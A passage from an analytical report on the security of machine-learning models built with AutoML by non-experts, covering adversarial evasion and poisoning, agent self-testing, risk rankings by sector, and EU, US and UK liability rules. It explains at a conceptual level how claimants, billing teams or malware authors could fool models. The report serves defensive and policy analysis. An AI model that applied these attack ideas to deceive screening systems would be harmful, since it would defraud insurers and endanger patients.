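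People who use only a provider's website are less exposed because they never install the affected software. However, an agent working for them may install it, and could choose an old version that appeared in its training data. These users would then have a responsibility that normally belongs to programmers, without knowing it. A contract may divide these duties, but users could still be unaware that the software was installed.

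Running the software oneself is not safer. H2O-3 is an open-source machine-learning platform with an AutoML tool. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-6507* (2025) records a critical flaw in it, rated 9.8 out of 10, that could let attackers run code and read files on the server. NSFOCUS's *H2O-3 JDBC Deserialization Vulnerability (CVE-2025-6544)* describes a later flaw that bypassed the protection against the first, and Averlon's *CVE-2026-3960* (2026) describes another. Everyone who ran an H2O-3 server had to install each fix. A hosted service is probably the better choice for an office with no technical staff, even if it fixes less than its customers assume.

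### Whether an agent can test its own work

The other argument is that the manager can tell the agent to check for security problems. There is some evidence that this helps. Kahn and Hastings cite research in which a short security instruction reduced vulnerabilities in GPT-4o's code by up to 56%, and models repaired about half of the flaws in their own code when asked. The results of the 2025 competition are more impressive. The AI systems there also produced acceptable repairs for 68% of the planted flaws they found, at an average cost of about $152 per task.

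The difficulty is that a model may overlook the same flaws when it tests code as when it writes it. Ghanem expresses this with a formula from earlier work on software reliability:

$$P_{\text{escape}}=\mathbb{E}[b]\,\mathbb{E}[t]+\operatorname{Cov}(b,t)$$

Here $b$ is the chance that the builder makes a certain flaw in a given task, and $t$ is the chance that the tester misses it. The covariance is positive if the two tend to fail on the same tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with both chances at 10%, and half are hard, with both at 50%. Each chance averages 30%, so multiplying the averages gives an estimate of 9% for the share of tasks that end with an undetected flaw. The actual share is 13%, the average of 1% for easy tasks and 25% for hard ones.

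If a tester also misses 30% of flaws on average, but does well on the tasks that the builder finds hard and badly on the easy ones, only 5% of tasks end with an undetected flaw. A different kind of tester can therefore catch more flaws than a second agent of the same kind. Ghanem recommends tools that follow fixed rules, such as code scanners, for the kinds of flaw they cover. A model from another company may help less than it seems, because both models may have learned from the same public code.

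It is still uncertain how strongly the failures of AI builders and AI testers are correlated. Ghanem cites research in which language models' errors became more alike as the models grew more capable, but he presents his claim about building, defending and testing as a hypothesis. Human specialists' errors are correlated too. In a classic experiment, 27 programs written separately by people failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain.

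The finished model needs testing as well as the code, and an agent could test it by attacking it. The agent could even ask the insurance manager which details a claimant can change, whereas AutoML tools don't prompt users for this information. The manager would still depend on the agent to choose a strong enough attack, since a weak one such as FGSM can make fragile networks look safe.

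## Where an unvetted automatic model is most dangerous

Strangers have far more to gain from fooling an insurer's claims screen than a sales forecast, even if the same AutoML tool built both. Five questions help to decide how much a weak model matters in a particular deployment:

1. Does anyone gain by fooling the model?
2. Can they reach its inputs, its training data or its outputs?
3. How severe is an error, and can anyone undo it?
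4. Does an independent person or system check the result?
5. Did anyone competent review the model before use?

### How the answers combine

If a model makes $N$ decisions, the expected harm is roughly

$$H=N\left[(1-a)\,e+a\,s\right](1-c)\,L$$

Here $a$ is the share of inputs that come from attackers, $s$ is the attack success rate, and $e$ is the error rate on all other inputs. A later check catches a share $c$ of the errors, and each remaining error causes an average loss of $L$. Attackers' motive mostly determines $a$, and their access mostly determines $s$. A competent review before release can lower both $e$ and $s$.

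A hypothetical model makes 10,000 decisions with no later check. It errs on 2% of ordinary inputs, and attackers succeed 80% of the time. If 1% of the inputs come from attackers, the model makes 198 ordinary errors and attackers cause another 80. If 5% do, it makes 190 ordinary errors and attackers cause 400. With no attackers, it makes 200 errors, and the attack success rate $s$ has no effect. Making the model more accurate would then prevent some errors, but making it harder to fool would not.

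When the stakes are high but there is no attacker, the problem is therefore more one of reliability than of security. Hundreds of US hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model, which is meant to warn staff of a life-threatening reaction to infection. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, describes an external test in which the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all hospital stays. The guide doesn't present the model as a product of AutoML and describes no attacker. A defence against PGD would not have helped these patients, who needed a model that worked in their hospital.

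Attacks need separate attention. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) points out that the pixel changes in such an attack have almost no chance of arising by accident. A hospital could therefore test a model on thousands of ordinary patients and learn very little about how it responds to an attack.

The formula leaves out a lot. Attackers choose the errors that benefit them most and avoid the cases that investigators look at, so these errors may do more harm than ordinary ones and be caught less often. A model that is easy to fool may also attract more attackers, so $a$ can rise with $s$.

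People's motives for fooling a model can also change after its release. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an insurer that pays for mole removal only after a melanoma classifier has examined the photograph. In a clinic, the patient and the doctor both want the classifier to be right, but once payment depends on its output, someone may profit from a wrong answer.

A later check helps only if it is independent of the model. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes automation bias, in which clinicians defer to an algorithm even when their own judgement would have been correct. A doctor who reads a scan before seeing the model's score is therefore a better safeguard than one who sees the score first.

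### What clinicians have built

Medicine has the clearest evidence of non-experts building models with AutoML. *Automated deep learning design for medical image classification by health-care professionals* (Faes, Wagner and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people with no coding or deep learning experience could make diagnostic image classifiers. Two physicians built the models after ten hours of self-study, according to Health Imaging's *Non-experts can create AI to classify radiology images*. They gave Google Cloud AutoML five public collections of eye scans, skin lesion images and chest X-rays, and the service used neural architecture search to choose the networks.

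Pang and colleagues' findings are more relevant to these networks than to most models that non-experts build, because these networks also came from a search. The match is still loose, since Google's search may have differed from the published methods. Faes and colleagues measured the classifiers' diagnostic performance but not their resistance to attack.

On tasks with two possible answers, the models detected between 73.3% and 97.0% of positive cases in images from the same collections as the training data. The researchers then tested a skin-lesion model on a separate collection from Edinburgh. It detected only 49% of positive cases, and only 52% of its positive answers were correct. A clinician who had run only the internal test would not have known this.

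*Clinical performance of automated machine learning* (Thirunavukarasu, Elangovan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research published up to July 2022 and found 82 studies that used 26 platforms. The number of papers rose from one in 2018 to 35 in 2021. Of the 82 studies, 53 aimed at diagnosis, 25 at prognosis and four at managing treatment. The studies used tables about as often as images, so research on image networks covers only part of what clinicians build.

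AutoML had the highest AUC in 28 of these studies' 37 comparisons with other methods or with clinicians. The text of 28 studies suggested that AutoML was superior to conventional methods, but Thirunavukarasu and colleagues judged that the results justified this in only 11 of them.

The median study met 14 of 27 items from a reporting guideline for early clinical tests of AI, and the best met 19. None met the items on ethics, on patient involvement, or on safety and errors in the results. Some teams may have checked for dangerous errors without reporting it, but readers would have had little evidence for deciding whether to trust one of these models.

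The platforms made outside checks harder. According to the review, Google's and Microsoft's services, along with Amazon's image service, did not let users export their finished models, and many platforms could not test a model on a large batch of new cases. With these limits, a clinician would struggle to test the model at another hospital and would have no model file to give to a security specialist.

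#### Evidence from 2026

In August 2026, medical researchers used Google's Vertex AI to detect glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, without writing any machine-learning code. *Code-Free Automated Machine Learning for Referable Glaucoma Classification From Retinal Fundus Photographs* (Bachir, Bachir and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on 7,632 photographs took just under two hours. On held-back images, the model recognised 91% of the cases that needed referral to a specialist and 94% of those that did not.

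These rates come from a balanced collection in which half of the photographs showed glaucoma that needed referral. Suppose a screening programme examines 1,000 people and 50 of them have it. At the same rates, the model would catch 45 or 46 of the 50 and raise 57 false alarms, so only about 44% of its alarms would be correct. The service reported 92.5% precision on the balanced test, and a non-expert could easily expect the same precision in a real clinic.

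The test may also have been too easy. Bachir and colleagues split the data by image rather than by patient, so photographs of the same eye could have ended up in both the training and test sets. They did not test the model on data from elsewhere.

Google did not tell the model's developers which architecture it had chosen, so they can't know whether the network came from a search, and a reviewer couldn't check the architecture for known weaknesses. They then put the model online, where it returned a confidence score for each class. Such detailed output makes a model easier to copy. This was a demonstration, and the developers say the model needs further validation before clinical use.

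Outside testing is rare for other kinds of clinical data too. *Methodological Approaches to and Reported Performance of Applications of Automated Machine Learning*, a review of diabetes prediction, found that only a few studies tested their models on outside data or on new patients over time, and performance sometimes fell in those tests. Many of the studies automated only part of the work, so a person still prepared the data and had some chance to notice a problem.

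AI agents could bring more clinicians into model building. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Machine Learning with Evidence-based Planning* (2026) says that most AutoML methods still require code, which keeps many clinical users away, and proposes a system that takes requests in ordinary language. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a prototype in which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote and tuned the training code for 12 tasks. Six clinicians who tried the system found that it understood their goals, but they wanted extensive external testing before anyone used such models on patients.

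This prototype also provides some evidence for letting non-experts take part. In one task, a model for recognising collapsed lungs relied partly on a shortcut, meaning something that tends to accompany a diagnosis without being a sign of it, such as a drainage tube when treatment has already begun. The clinicians' practical knowledge helped reduce the partial correlation between the model's output and the shortcut from 0.53 to 0.07. Someone who knows medicine but not machine learning can therefore remove a weakness that an automated search for accuracy might keep.

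It is much less clear how many of these models are used to treat patients. Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice*, write that relatively few clinical machine-learning models of any kind have entered routine use. Many studies stop after testing a model on old records. The evidence shows that clinicians can build models with AutoML and often do so for research, but not that hospitals depend on the results.

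### Who would attack a medical model

Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019) reports that Samuel Finlayson expected trouble where the person who supplies the data wants something different from the person who runs the model. In medicine, that conflict is sharpest over money. Few people have a reason to make a scan look healthier or sicker than it is, and Finlayson said there were "way more effective ways to kill a person" than manipulating a cancer diagnosis.

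US doctors send insurers codes that describe the patient's condition and treatment. Insurers use software, and increasingly machine learning, to look for fraud in these claims. Some providers upcode, meaning they systematically enter codes for more expensive services than they performed. Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate that medical fraud is worth $250 billion a year.

Some adjustments are not clearly fraud. The website of the Endocrine Society, a medical association, advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject that combination, and to use codes for the specific conditions that make up the syndrome instead, such as high blood pressure. The claim is truthful either way, but the choice of codes changes the insurer's decision. Software could search for many such combinations automatically, and a billing team that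 had copied the insurer's model could test them privately.

Attacks on medical images also work in the laboratory. Finlayson and colleagues fooled three accurate classifiers. One was more than 99% confident that a mole was harmless, but after changes to the image too small for a person to see, it was 100% confident that the mole was malignant. Other research they cite shows that rotation alone can fool a classifier, and a dermatologist could rotate a picture by turning the camera.

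One suggested defence is to store a digital fingerprint of each image when the camera takes it. If someone later changed the file, its fingerprint would no longer match the stored one, which would expose the tampering. The fingerprint would not expose a misleading camera angle, because the doctor chooses the angle before the camera takes the image.

Attackers may also have sympathetic motives. A doctor might add phrases to a record so that an automated system approves a painkiller that a patient badly needs. A new drug's maker might alter post-treatment images if a regulator relied on an algorithm to measure improvement. Borderline cases are especially hard to check, since specialists may disagree about the correct diagnosis even when the image is unaltered.

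In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found an advanced attack of this kind in health care, although cruder manipulation was very common. Billing teams may see no need for gradient-based attacks while ordinary upcoding still works.

Few hospitals have the staff to test a clinical model against attacks before release. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) says that health care guidance already recommends such tests, but that teams without a specialist find them hard to carry out. In the study, an AI agent completed six test tasks in about 25 minutes, whereas a manual audit would take weeks. However, each new clinical model needs its own version of the task, and the agent needs the model file, so a clinician whose hosted service doesn't allow exports could not use this method.

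### Fraud, credit and insurance

Someone who files a false claim or exaggerates their income gains directly if the model accepts the false information. They supply part of the model's input and usually learn the outcome, so they can adjust their next attempt. Any fraud the insurer misses can also enter the training data labelled as honest.

The direct evidence that AutoML is used in these jobs comes from two fraud detectors described in Xin and colleagues' interviews. Both belonged to large organisations, so these cases can't show what a small insurer does or how common AutoML is in banking today.

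Laboratory attacks on credit data succeed easily, but the attacker has unusual advantages. Djilani and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the model and allowed larger changes to a record (a limit of 0.5) than they used when building their defences (0.3). A real applicant can alter only a few columns and knows much less about the model.

The rules in these experiments only test whether a record is plausible, though. For example, a rule might require that a salary not be negative, and an invented salary can pass it. A bank that asks for payslips has an independent check on the salary, but a lender that approves small loans in seconds on the applicant's word doesn't. A non-expert who builds the lender's model may not realise how much the model's safety depends on such a check.

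Most of the harm is financial, and some of it is reversible. An insurer can recover a payment or absorb the loss while successful attacks are few. But losses can grow quickly once someone finds a trick that works, because they can repeat it or sell it. Honest customers may also suffer if the insurer tightens its rules for everyone in response. An applicant who is wrongly refused a loan may lose a home or a business.

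### Intrusion and malware detection

Anyone who writes malware wants security software to miss it, so the question of motive hardly arises. Attackers also write the input themselves and can often change it many times at little cost. If each version has a chance $p$ of getting past a detector, and the versions succeed or fail independently, then the chance that at least one of $k$ versions gets through is

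$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If an attacker tries 100 versions of a malicious file, a detector that stops 98% of such files would let at least one through about 87% of the time, assuming each attempt is independent. Real versions resemble one another, so a detector that stops one will often stop the next, and a burst of failed attempts may alert the defenders. Still, the attacker may need only one success to steal data or lock a company's files, and the company may be unable to undo either.

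There is little evidence that anyone relies on AutoML for this work. *AutoML in Cybersecurity* measured how well the tools perform on public datasets, not how many companies use them. Its intended readers are software engineers and security developers, who are more likely than hospital managers to think about attackers.

They could still miss some of the tools' mistakes. For instance, a port number is a label that tells a computer which program should receive a message, and the study warns against treating it as a quantity. A model that does so might learn to trust any traffic above a certain port number, and an attacker could then pick a higher one.

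Security teams usually have other defences that can limit the damage when a detector fails, such as access controls, backups and staff who investigate alerts. These defences help less in a small firm that uses one automatic model in place of a security team.

### Industrial control and energy

An error could do the most damage in controlling a power station or a chemical plant, where the evidence about AutoML is also weakest. The closest example is the maintenance study that applied AutoGluon to Scania lorries, but forecasting which part will fail is quite different from controlling a plant. The analysis below is based on the five questions, without evidence that anyone uses AutoML for control.

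A hostile government or an extortionist might gain from causing a blackout. But unlike the details of a claim, a power plant's sensor readings don't normally come from the public, so an attacker would have to break into the network or tamper with the equipment to falsify them. That access might also let them operate the controls directly, in which case fooling the model would mainly help them hide the damage.

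The effect of an error depends on what the model does. If it predicts that a pump will last another month and the pump fails early, the plant may lose a day's production. If the model opens and closes valves by itself, a mistake could injure people before anyone notices. A mechanical relief valve is a good independent check because it opens at a set pressure whatever the software predicts. Another program that reads the same false sensor data would provide much less protection.

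A non-expert could unintentionally create a risk by giving an advisory model more authority. An engineer might build a maintenance forecast with AutoML, find it accurate for six months, and then connect it to the system that schedules shutdowns. Fooling the same model would now have a physical effect, and any earlier review would not have covered this use.

### Hiring and public benefits

*Designing for Ethical AI* describes how human-resources staff can use AutoML to screen CVs, predict resignations and inform promotions. It says this use is increasing but does not measure it. Sun and colleagues' interviews provide one definite case, the researcher at a small human-resources company who used AutoML for client work.

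Job applicants have a motive to fool a CV screen, and they write its input. They may not need technical skill, since copying phrases from the job advertisement could be enough. If this works, the applicant usually gains only an interview, where the interviewer assesses them independently. The employer loses some time, and a better candidate may lose a chance at the job.

The model can do more harm when nobody attacks it. It may learn from past decisions to reject people from certain groups, perhaps through a column such as postcode that partly reveals their background. Rejected applicants don't get an interview that could expose the mistake, and they may never learn why they were rejected. *Designing for Ethical AI* found that many interfaces encouraged users to trust the output too readily and that most tools gave them no meaningful way to override decisions about fairness.

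Some places require bias audits or human oversight for automated hiring. These reviews can catch discrimination, but an auditor who compares acceptance rates between groups might not notice that a particular phrase gets almost any applicant accepted.

Public benefits combine features of hiring and insurance. Organised fraudsters can profit by submitting false applications. But a family wrongly refused support may be unable to pay rent, and a successful appeal months later won't fully repair the damage. *Designing for Ethical AI* covers only hiring, so it provides no evidence that benefits agencies use AutoML. If an agency does, reviewing refusals would protect honest claimants, and checking a random sample of approvals would help reveal attacks.

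### Whether attackers have fooled AutoML-built models in service

Attackers have fooled machine-learning systems in use. They have disguised phishing pages, tried to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, and carried out evasion and poisoning attacks on companies in Grosse and colleagues' survey. None of these accounts identifies the target as a model built with AutoML, but none came from a search for such models, so the lack of reported cases is weak evidence that no such attack has taken place.

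Attacks could be rare, because few clinical models are in routine use and many other AutoML models probably make forecasts that no outsider wants to change. Attackers also have simpler options. The intruders who broke into AI platforms in October 2026 mainly wanted keys to paid models, and dishonest billing teams can upcode without knowing anything about machine learning.

Victims may also be failing to notice attacks. None of the practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored for them, and a successful evasion can look like an honest claim. Even a company that finds the fraud may blame a dishonest customer without asking why the model accepted the claim.

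Companies that do notice an attack have little reason to publish the details. A public report might embarrass the company and show others how to repeat the attack. It might also leave out how the company built the model, which outsiders usually can't work out. Bachir and colleagues could not name the architecture of a model they had built.

An invented example shows how little the lack of public cases proves. Suppose attackers have fooled 50 AutoML-built models. The victims notice 20% of these attacks, trace 30% of those to the model, and publish 20% of the ones they trace with enough detail to identify AutoML. The expected number of public cases is

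$$50\times0.2\times0.3\times0.2=0.6$$

If the reports arise independently, the chance of seeing none is about 55%, so a lack of public cases would be unsurprising even after dozens of successful attacks.

The best explanation probably differs between settings. In medical diagnosis, the most plausible explanation is that attacks are rare, because attackers have weak motives and few models are in use. In fraud detection and insurance, it seems more likely that attacks go unnoticed, because the motive is strong and a successful attack leaves a record that looks normal.

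### Ranking the settings

The ranking below is a reasoned judgement about attacks on unvetted models, not a measurement. Fraud, credit and insurance come first because many people have a motive to attack these models and direct access to them, and because the cases a model approves may go unchecked. There is also direct evidence that people have built fraud detectors with AutoML. Medical billing belongs in the same group because it involves the same conflict over payment.

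Intrusion and malware detection could easily change places with it in this ranking. The attackers are more skilled and the damage can be worse, but the people who build these detectors are more likely to know about security and have other defences. Medical diagnosis comes last only because few people gain from attacking it. It would be near the top of a ranking by harm from ordinary errors, along with public benefits and industrial control.

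| Setting, most concerning first | Motive and access | Harm from an error | Check on the result | Review before use | What would change the rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, credit and insurance, including medical billing | Strong motive; claimants and applicants write part of the input and learn the outcome | Mostly financial and partly recoverable, but attackers can repeat it | Often weak for approved cases | One large financial company required a security review; practice elsewhere is unclear | Lower if staff verify key facts and investigate a random sample of approvals |
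| Intrusion and malware detection | Constant motive; attackers write the input and can retry cheaply | Possible theft or lasting damage from one miss | Other security tools and staff, where they exist | Unclear, though the builders probably know some security | First if the model is a small firm's only defence |
| Hiring and public benefits | Moderate motive in hiring, stronger in benefits; applicants write the input | A lost job or income, which an appeal may not fully repair | Interviews check accepted applicants, but rejected ones may get no check | Bias audits in some places, which may miss attacks | Higher if a benefits agency pays claims automatically |
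| Industrial control and energy | Few but capable attackers; access usually requires a break-in | From lost production to deaths | Physical safety devices, where they work independently | Unclear | First if the model controls equipment without an independent safeguard |
| Medical diagnosis | Weak motive in ordinary care; access to images varies | Possible death or lasting injury | A clinician, if they judge the case independently | External tests are uncommon in AutoML studies, and security tests are hard without a specialist | Much higher if payment or drug approval depends on the output |

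## Who is responsible under law and contract

Suppose a hospital analyst uses a cloud AutoML service to build a model that triages emergency patients from their age, symptoms and first measurements, and the hospital uses it on every shift. Contracts and the law both make the hospital responsible for most of the security work: protecting patient records, keeping outsiders from copying or replacing the model, and finding out whether false inputs can fool it (evasion). The hospital has this responsibility even if nobody there knows what evasion is.

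### What the cloud contract leaves to the hospital

Cloud companies publish statements that divide responsibility for security between themselves and their customers. Under the 2025 version of Amazon's statement, Amazon was responsible for the buildings, machines, network and software that run the service. Customers were responsible for their own data, who could access it, and how they configured what they rented. Microsoft made customers responsible for data, accounts and access in every type of service. Google divided responsibility similarly but also promised "shared fate", under which it helps customers with secure default settings and ready-made configurations.

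The provider is responsible if an intruder gets into its data centre, and the hospital is responsible if the analyst leaves a storage folder open. Responsibility for default permissions is less clear, because the provider chooses them but customers themselves had to narrow several of the risky defaults in Google's and Microsoft's services.

EU data protection law gives the provider a more direct duty. The hospital is the controller because it decides why and how to use the records, and the cloud company is a processor because it handles them on the hospital's behalf. Both must secure personal data, regardless of how the provider describes shared responsibility in its marketing. This duty covers the records but not the model's resistance to attack.

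None of the three 2025 statements made the provider responsible for testing a customer's finished model against attacks. Amazon's responsible AI policy came closest to mentioning such a test. It required customers who used Amazon's services for consequential decisions, including medical diagnosis, to assess the risks and add suitable testing and human oversight. The hospital therefore has to test the triage model or pay someone qualified to do it.

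Google's general cloud terms barred customers from "high risk activities", where a failure could reasonably lead to death or injury. Hospital triage might fit that description, because a model's error could delay treatment for a heart attack. Google also markets its cloud to hospitals, so it is unclear whether it would apply the clause to them. An analyst who clicked "accept" may not know that the clause could apply.

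Standard cloud terms commonly limit the provider's liability to about a year's fees. A hospital that pays €5,000 a year could recover only about that much under the contract, even if a fault in the service led to a claim for €1 million. A large hospital group may be able to negotiate better terms, but a small clinic probably can't.

### Why the hospital becomes the provider

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on the "provider" of a "high-risk" system. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can be high-risk either because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, or because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under certain EU product laws and needs an outside assessment.

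Annex III includes systems that triage emergency patients, as the law firm Osborne Clarke notes. Under the draft guidelines, one such module can make a whole system high-risk, so a dashboard that also plans beds could become high-risk if the triage model is added to it. The triage model may also count as a medical device, according to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. A model that only predicts readmissions would probably fall outside the triage category, even if the analyst built it with the same tool.

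Under the Act's definitions, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use". A deployer is an organisation that uses a system under its authority. The hospital built the triage model through its employee and uses it on its own patients, so it is both provider and deployer, even though it sells nothing.

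A hospital probably cannot avoid the duties by arguing that its internal tool carries no name or trademark. If that argument worked, any organisation could avoid them by leaving off the label, and the words "for own use" would have little effect. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a binding interpretation. The Commission's guidelines will remain non-binding even in their final form.

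Holding both roles removes a useful check. A hospital buying a triage system can ask the company for test results and refuse to buy without them. If the hospital builds its own, it has to both write and follow the instructions for use, and there is no separate buyer to demand test results.

#### When someone else's system becomes yours

The European Commission's *Article 25* covers organisations that start with an existing system. A hospital takes on the provider's duties if it puts its name on a high-risk system, modifies one substantially, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, if a hospital buys software that forecasts how busy the emergency department will be and starts using its scores to rank patients, it becomes the provider of that triage system.

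The original seller stops being the provider of that system but must still help by supplying technical documentation, details of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. It avoids these duties if it has clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system.

The hospital with the AutoML model is a provider even without Article 25, because it developed the system. The cloud company fits better under Article 25(4), which covers anyone who supplies tools or services "used or integrated" in a high-risk system. That wording seems broad enough to cover a service that trains the model, even if no part of the service remains in it. The hospital and the cloud company must specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the hospital needs to comply.

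The difference could matter in a dispute because the fourth paragraph does not exempt suppliers who disclaim high-risk uses. A cloud company might therefore prefer to argue that its AutoML service is itself an AI system whose purpose the hospital changed, and that its terms gave clear enough warning by banning high-risk activities. No court appears to have decided this.

The fourth paragraph exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools. A hospital therefore can't demand such an agreement from AutoGluon's developers, but it can demand one from the supplier of a hosted service it pays for. The exemption doesn't cover general-purpose AI models, even those under an open-source licence. This could matter when an AI agent writes the training code, although the agent's supplier could object that the language model helped to build the triage system and isn't part of it.

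*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026 so that breaching these duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The new rule covers "providers and operators", so a hospital that never obtained the agreement could be liable as well as the cloud company.

### What the hospital must do about attacks

Article 16 of the Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires providers to ensure that their high-risk systems meet the Act's technical requirements. One of these, Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires a system to be resilient against outsiders who exploit its weaknesses to change its use, outputs or performance. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, defences must address, where appropriate, data or model poisoning, evasion, attacks on confidentiality,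 and flaws in the model.

That list covers most of the attacks on AutoML models. Model poisoning includes tampering with pretrained parts, which is one way to plant a backdoor. Membership inference is an attack on confidentiality, and functionality stealing may be one too, since the copy reveals how the model works.

Article 15 does not specify a minimum robust accuracy or a test. It requires defences suited to the risks and circumstances, which is sensible because a triage model and a face scanner have different attackers. But an analyst could run one weak attack such as FGSM, get a good result and believe that the model complies. Technical standards should eventually give more detail on which tests are adequate, but the amending regulation cites their delay as a reason for postponing the rules.

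Often, nobody outside a hospital has to check the hospital's own triage model. Under the EU AI Act, biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, are the only Annex III systems that can require an outside assessment, so the hospital assesses its triage model itself. If the model is also a medical device, EU device law will often require an assessment by an outside organisation called a notified body. However, that law also lets health institutions make some devices for their own patients without that assessment if they meet certain conditions. An in-house model could therefore be high-risk because of its use and still reach patients without an independent assessment.

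The EU's medical device rules address the risks of medical software but do not explicitly address the risks specific to AI, according to the EU's coordination group for medical devices (MDCG, 2025). The AI Act addresses those risks, and both sets of rules apply to a device that contains a high-risk AI system.

Under the amendment, a high-risk system that meets the security requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also meets the cybersecurity part of Article 15. This probably does not help this hospital, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices and covers only products made available on the market, not a model for the hospital's own use.

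The Act also does not guarantee that the person building the model understands the risks. Since July 2026, providers and deployers have had to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they do not have to ensure that anyone reaches a particular level. Small companies may use a simplified form for their technical documentation, which reduces paperwork but does not provide them with anyone to test security.

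#### Where the high-risk rules don't reach

The strictest rules do not always apply where attackers have most to gain. Annex III of the EU AI Act covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance, but it exempts systems that detect financial fraud. An insurer may therefore have no duty under Article 15 to protect the model it uses to screen claims for fraud.

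The product route doesn't cover this case, because the European Commission's draft guidelines exclude purely financial loss from the dangers that make something a safety component. They give billing controls and claims processing as examples of functions unrelated to safety. This is reasonable for a law about health, safety and fundamental rights, but it means an insurer has to find its own reasons to protect the model from attack, such as the money it could lose.

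Industrial systems are more likely to qualify as safety components. Under the draft guidelines, a system that detects wear in parts whose failure could injure someone performs a safety function. A system that only makes a household gas boiler more efficient can also qualify if its failure could cause a fire or release carbon monoxide. An engineer who connects a maintenance forecasting model to a plant's controls may therefore turn the model into a safety component without changing it. The model becomes high-risk only if the plant equipment also falls under one of the listed product laws and needs an outside assessment.

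The July amendment removed machinery from the products to which the Act's technical requirements apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### The postponed dates

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The high-risk rules for Annex III, which were due in August 2026, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which reflects the July amendment, lists the same dates and no later change.

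A triage model that is also a medical device could fall under both dates. The amendment doesn't specify which one applies, so a cautious hospital would prepare for December 2027. The amendment also postpones the supplier's duty to agree on what information and help it will provide. Until that duty takes effect, the hospital can get access for attack testing only if the cloud company offers it or agrees to it in a contract.

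The Act applies to a system that was in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those in some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The exemption gives a hospital a reason to launch its model in November 2027 and then avoid changing it, although security may require changes.

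Automatic retraining makes this rule hard to apply. Refitting the same model to last month's patients probably isn't a significant change in design. But an AutoML service may repeat its model search each time it retrains, and replace boosted trees with a neural network that uses different columns. That looks much more like a new design, and the analyst might not notice the change.

### How US and UK rules assign the work

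US law focuses on companies that seek permission to sell a medical device. Since 2023, anyone who applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a device that contains software and can connect to the internet has had to submit a plan for finding and fixing security flaws, show processes that keep the device reasonably secure, and list its software components. If a company sold the triage model, these duties would fall on that company and not on a cloud provider that had only supplied the training tool, because the provider would have no application to file.

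The law is less clear about models that hospitals build for their own patients. The US legal definition of a device excludes some software that only supports a clinician's decision, and a hospital that never seeks permission to sell its model may never submit a security plan. The US approach therefore protects buyers of commercial devices more than it protects patients whose hospital builds its own model.

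The FDA's rules for models that change are clearer than the EU's. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes, how the manufacturer will test them, and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a plan might let the manufacturer retrain the same boosted-tree model every month if each new version still detects at least 90% of urgent cases on a fixed test set. A plan would be harder to write for an AutoML search that can choose almost any model.

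The EU's definition of a substantial modification similarly excludes changes that the provider planned in its first assessment. Under either system, someone has to decide in advance what the tool may change. A plan could also require the manufacturer to repeat an attack test after each retraining, although accuracy is the more obvious thing to check.

The UK government published a voluntary code of practice for AI cyber security in January 2025. It became the basis of a technical specification from ETSI, a European standards body, and then of a European standard, EN 304 223. The code assigns its 13 principles by role. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy it in their own infrastructure, and data custodians control data access and integrity.

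Unlike a general cloud contract, the code covers testing directly. Developers must ensure that what they release has been security tested, and system operators must test a system before deploying it, with the developer's support. The hospital again appears to hold all three roles, so it would have to support its own testing. The cloud company might also count as a developer because its software created the model, but the code is voluntary, so the hospital could not use it to make the company help.

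| Rules | The hospital's role | What the toolmaker owes | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud contracts | Customer, responsible for its data, settings and use | A secure service | Binding, largely on the provider's terms |
| EU AI Act | Provider and deployer | Agreed information, access and help, unless the tool is free and open-source | Law, from 2 December 2027 for emergency triage |
| US device law | Manufacturer if it seeks permission to sell; otherwise unclear | Little, unless it sells the device | Law |
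| UK code and ETSI standard | Developer, system operator and data custodian | Possibly a developer's duties | Voluntary |

### Whether the hospital should carry the duty

There is a good case for holding the hospital responsible. It knows that patients describe their own pain but a nurse measures their blood pressure. If word spreads that mentioning chest pain gets people seen sooner, the hospital can find out first and tell staff to rely more on the measurements. A cloud company sees only column names, which may not be useful. The hospital also decides whether to use a model and whether a doctor reviews its ranking.

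Making toolmakers responsible for every use could also backfire. A company that can't tell whether customers are building triage models or sales forecasts might ban all medical work, or raise everyone's prices to cover the risks of a few. Hospitals that needed a model might then use free software with no support. The same concern applies to open-source developers, who often earn nothing from their tools and don't know who uses them. The exemption in Article 25 protects these developers but leaves their users with nobody to ask for help.

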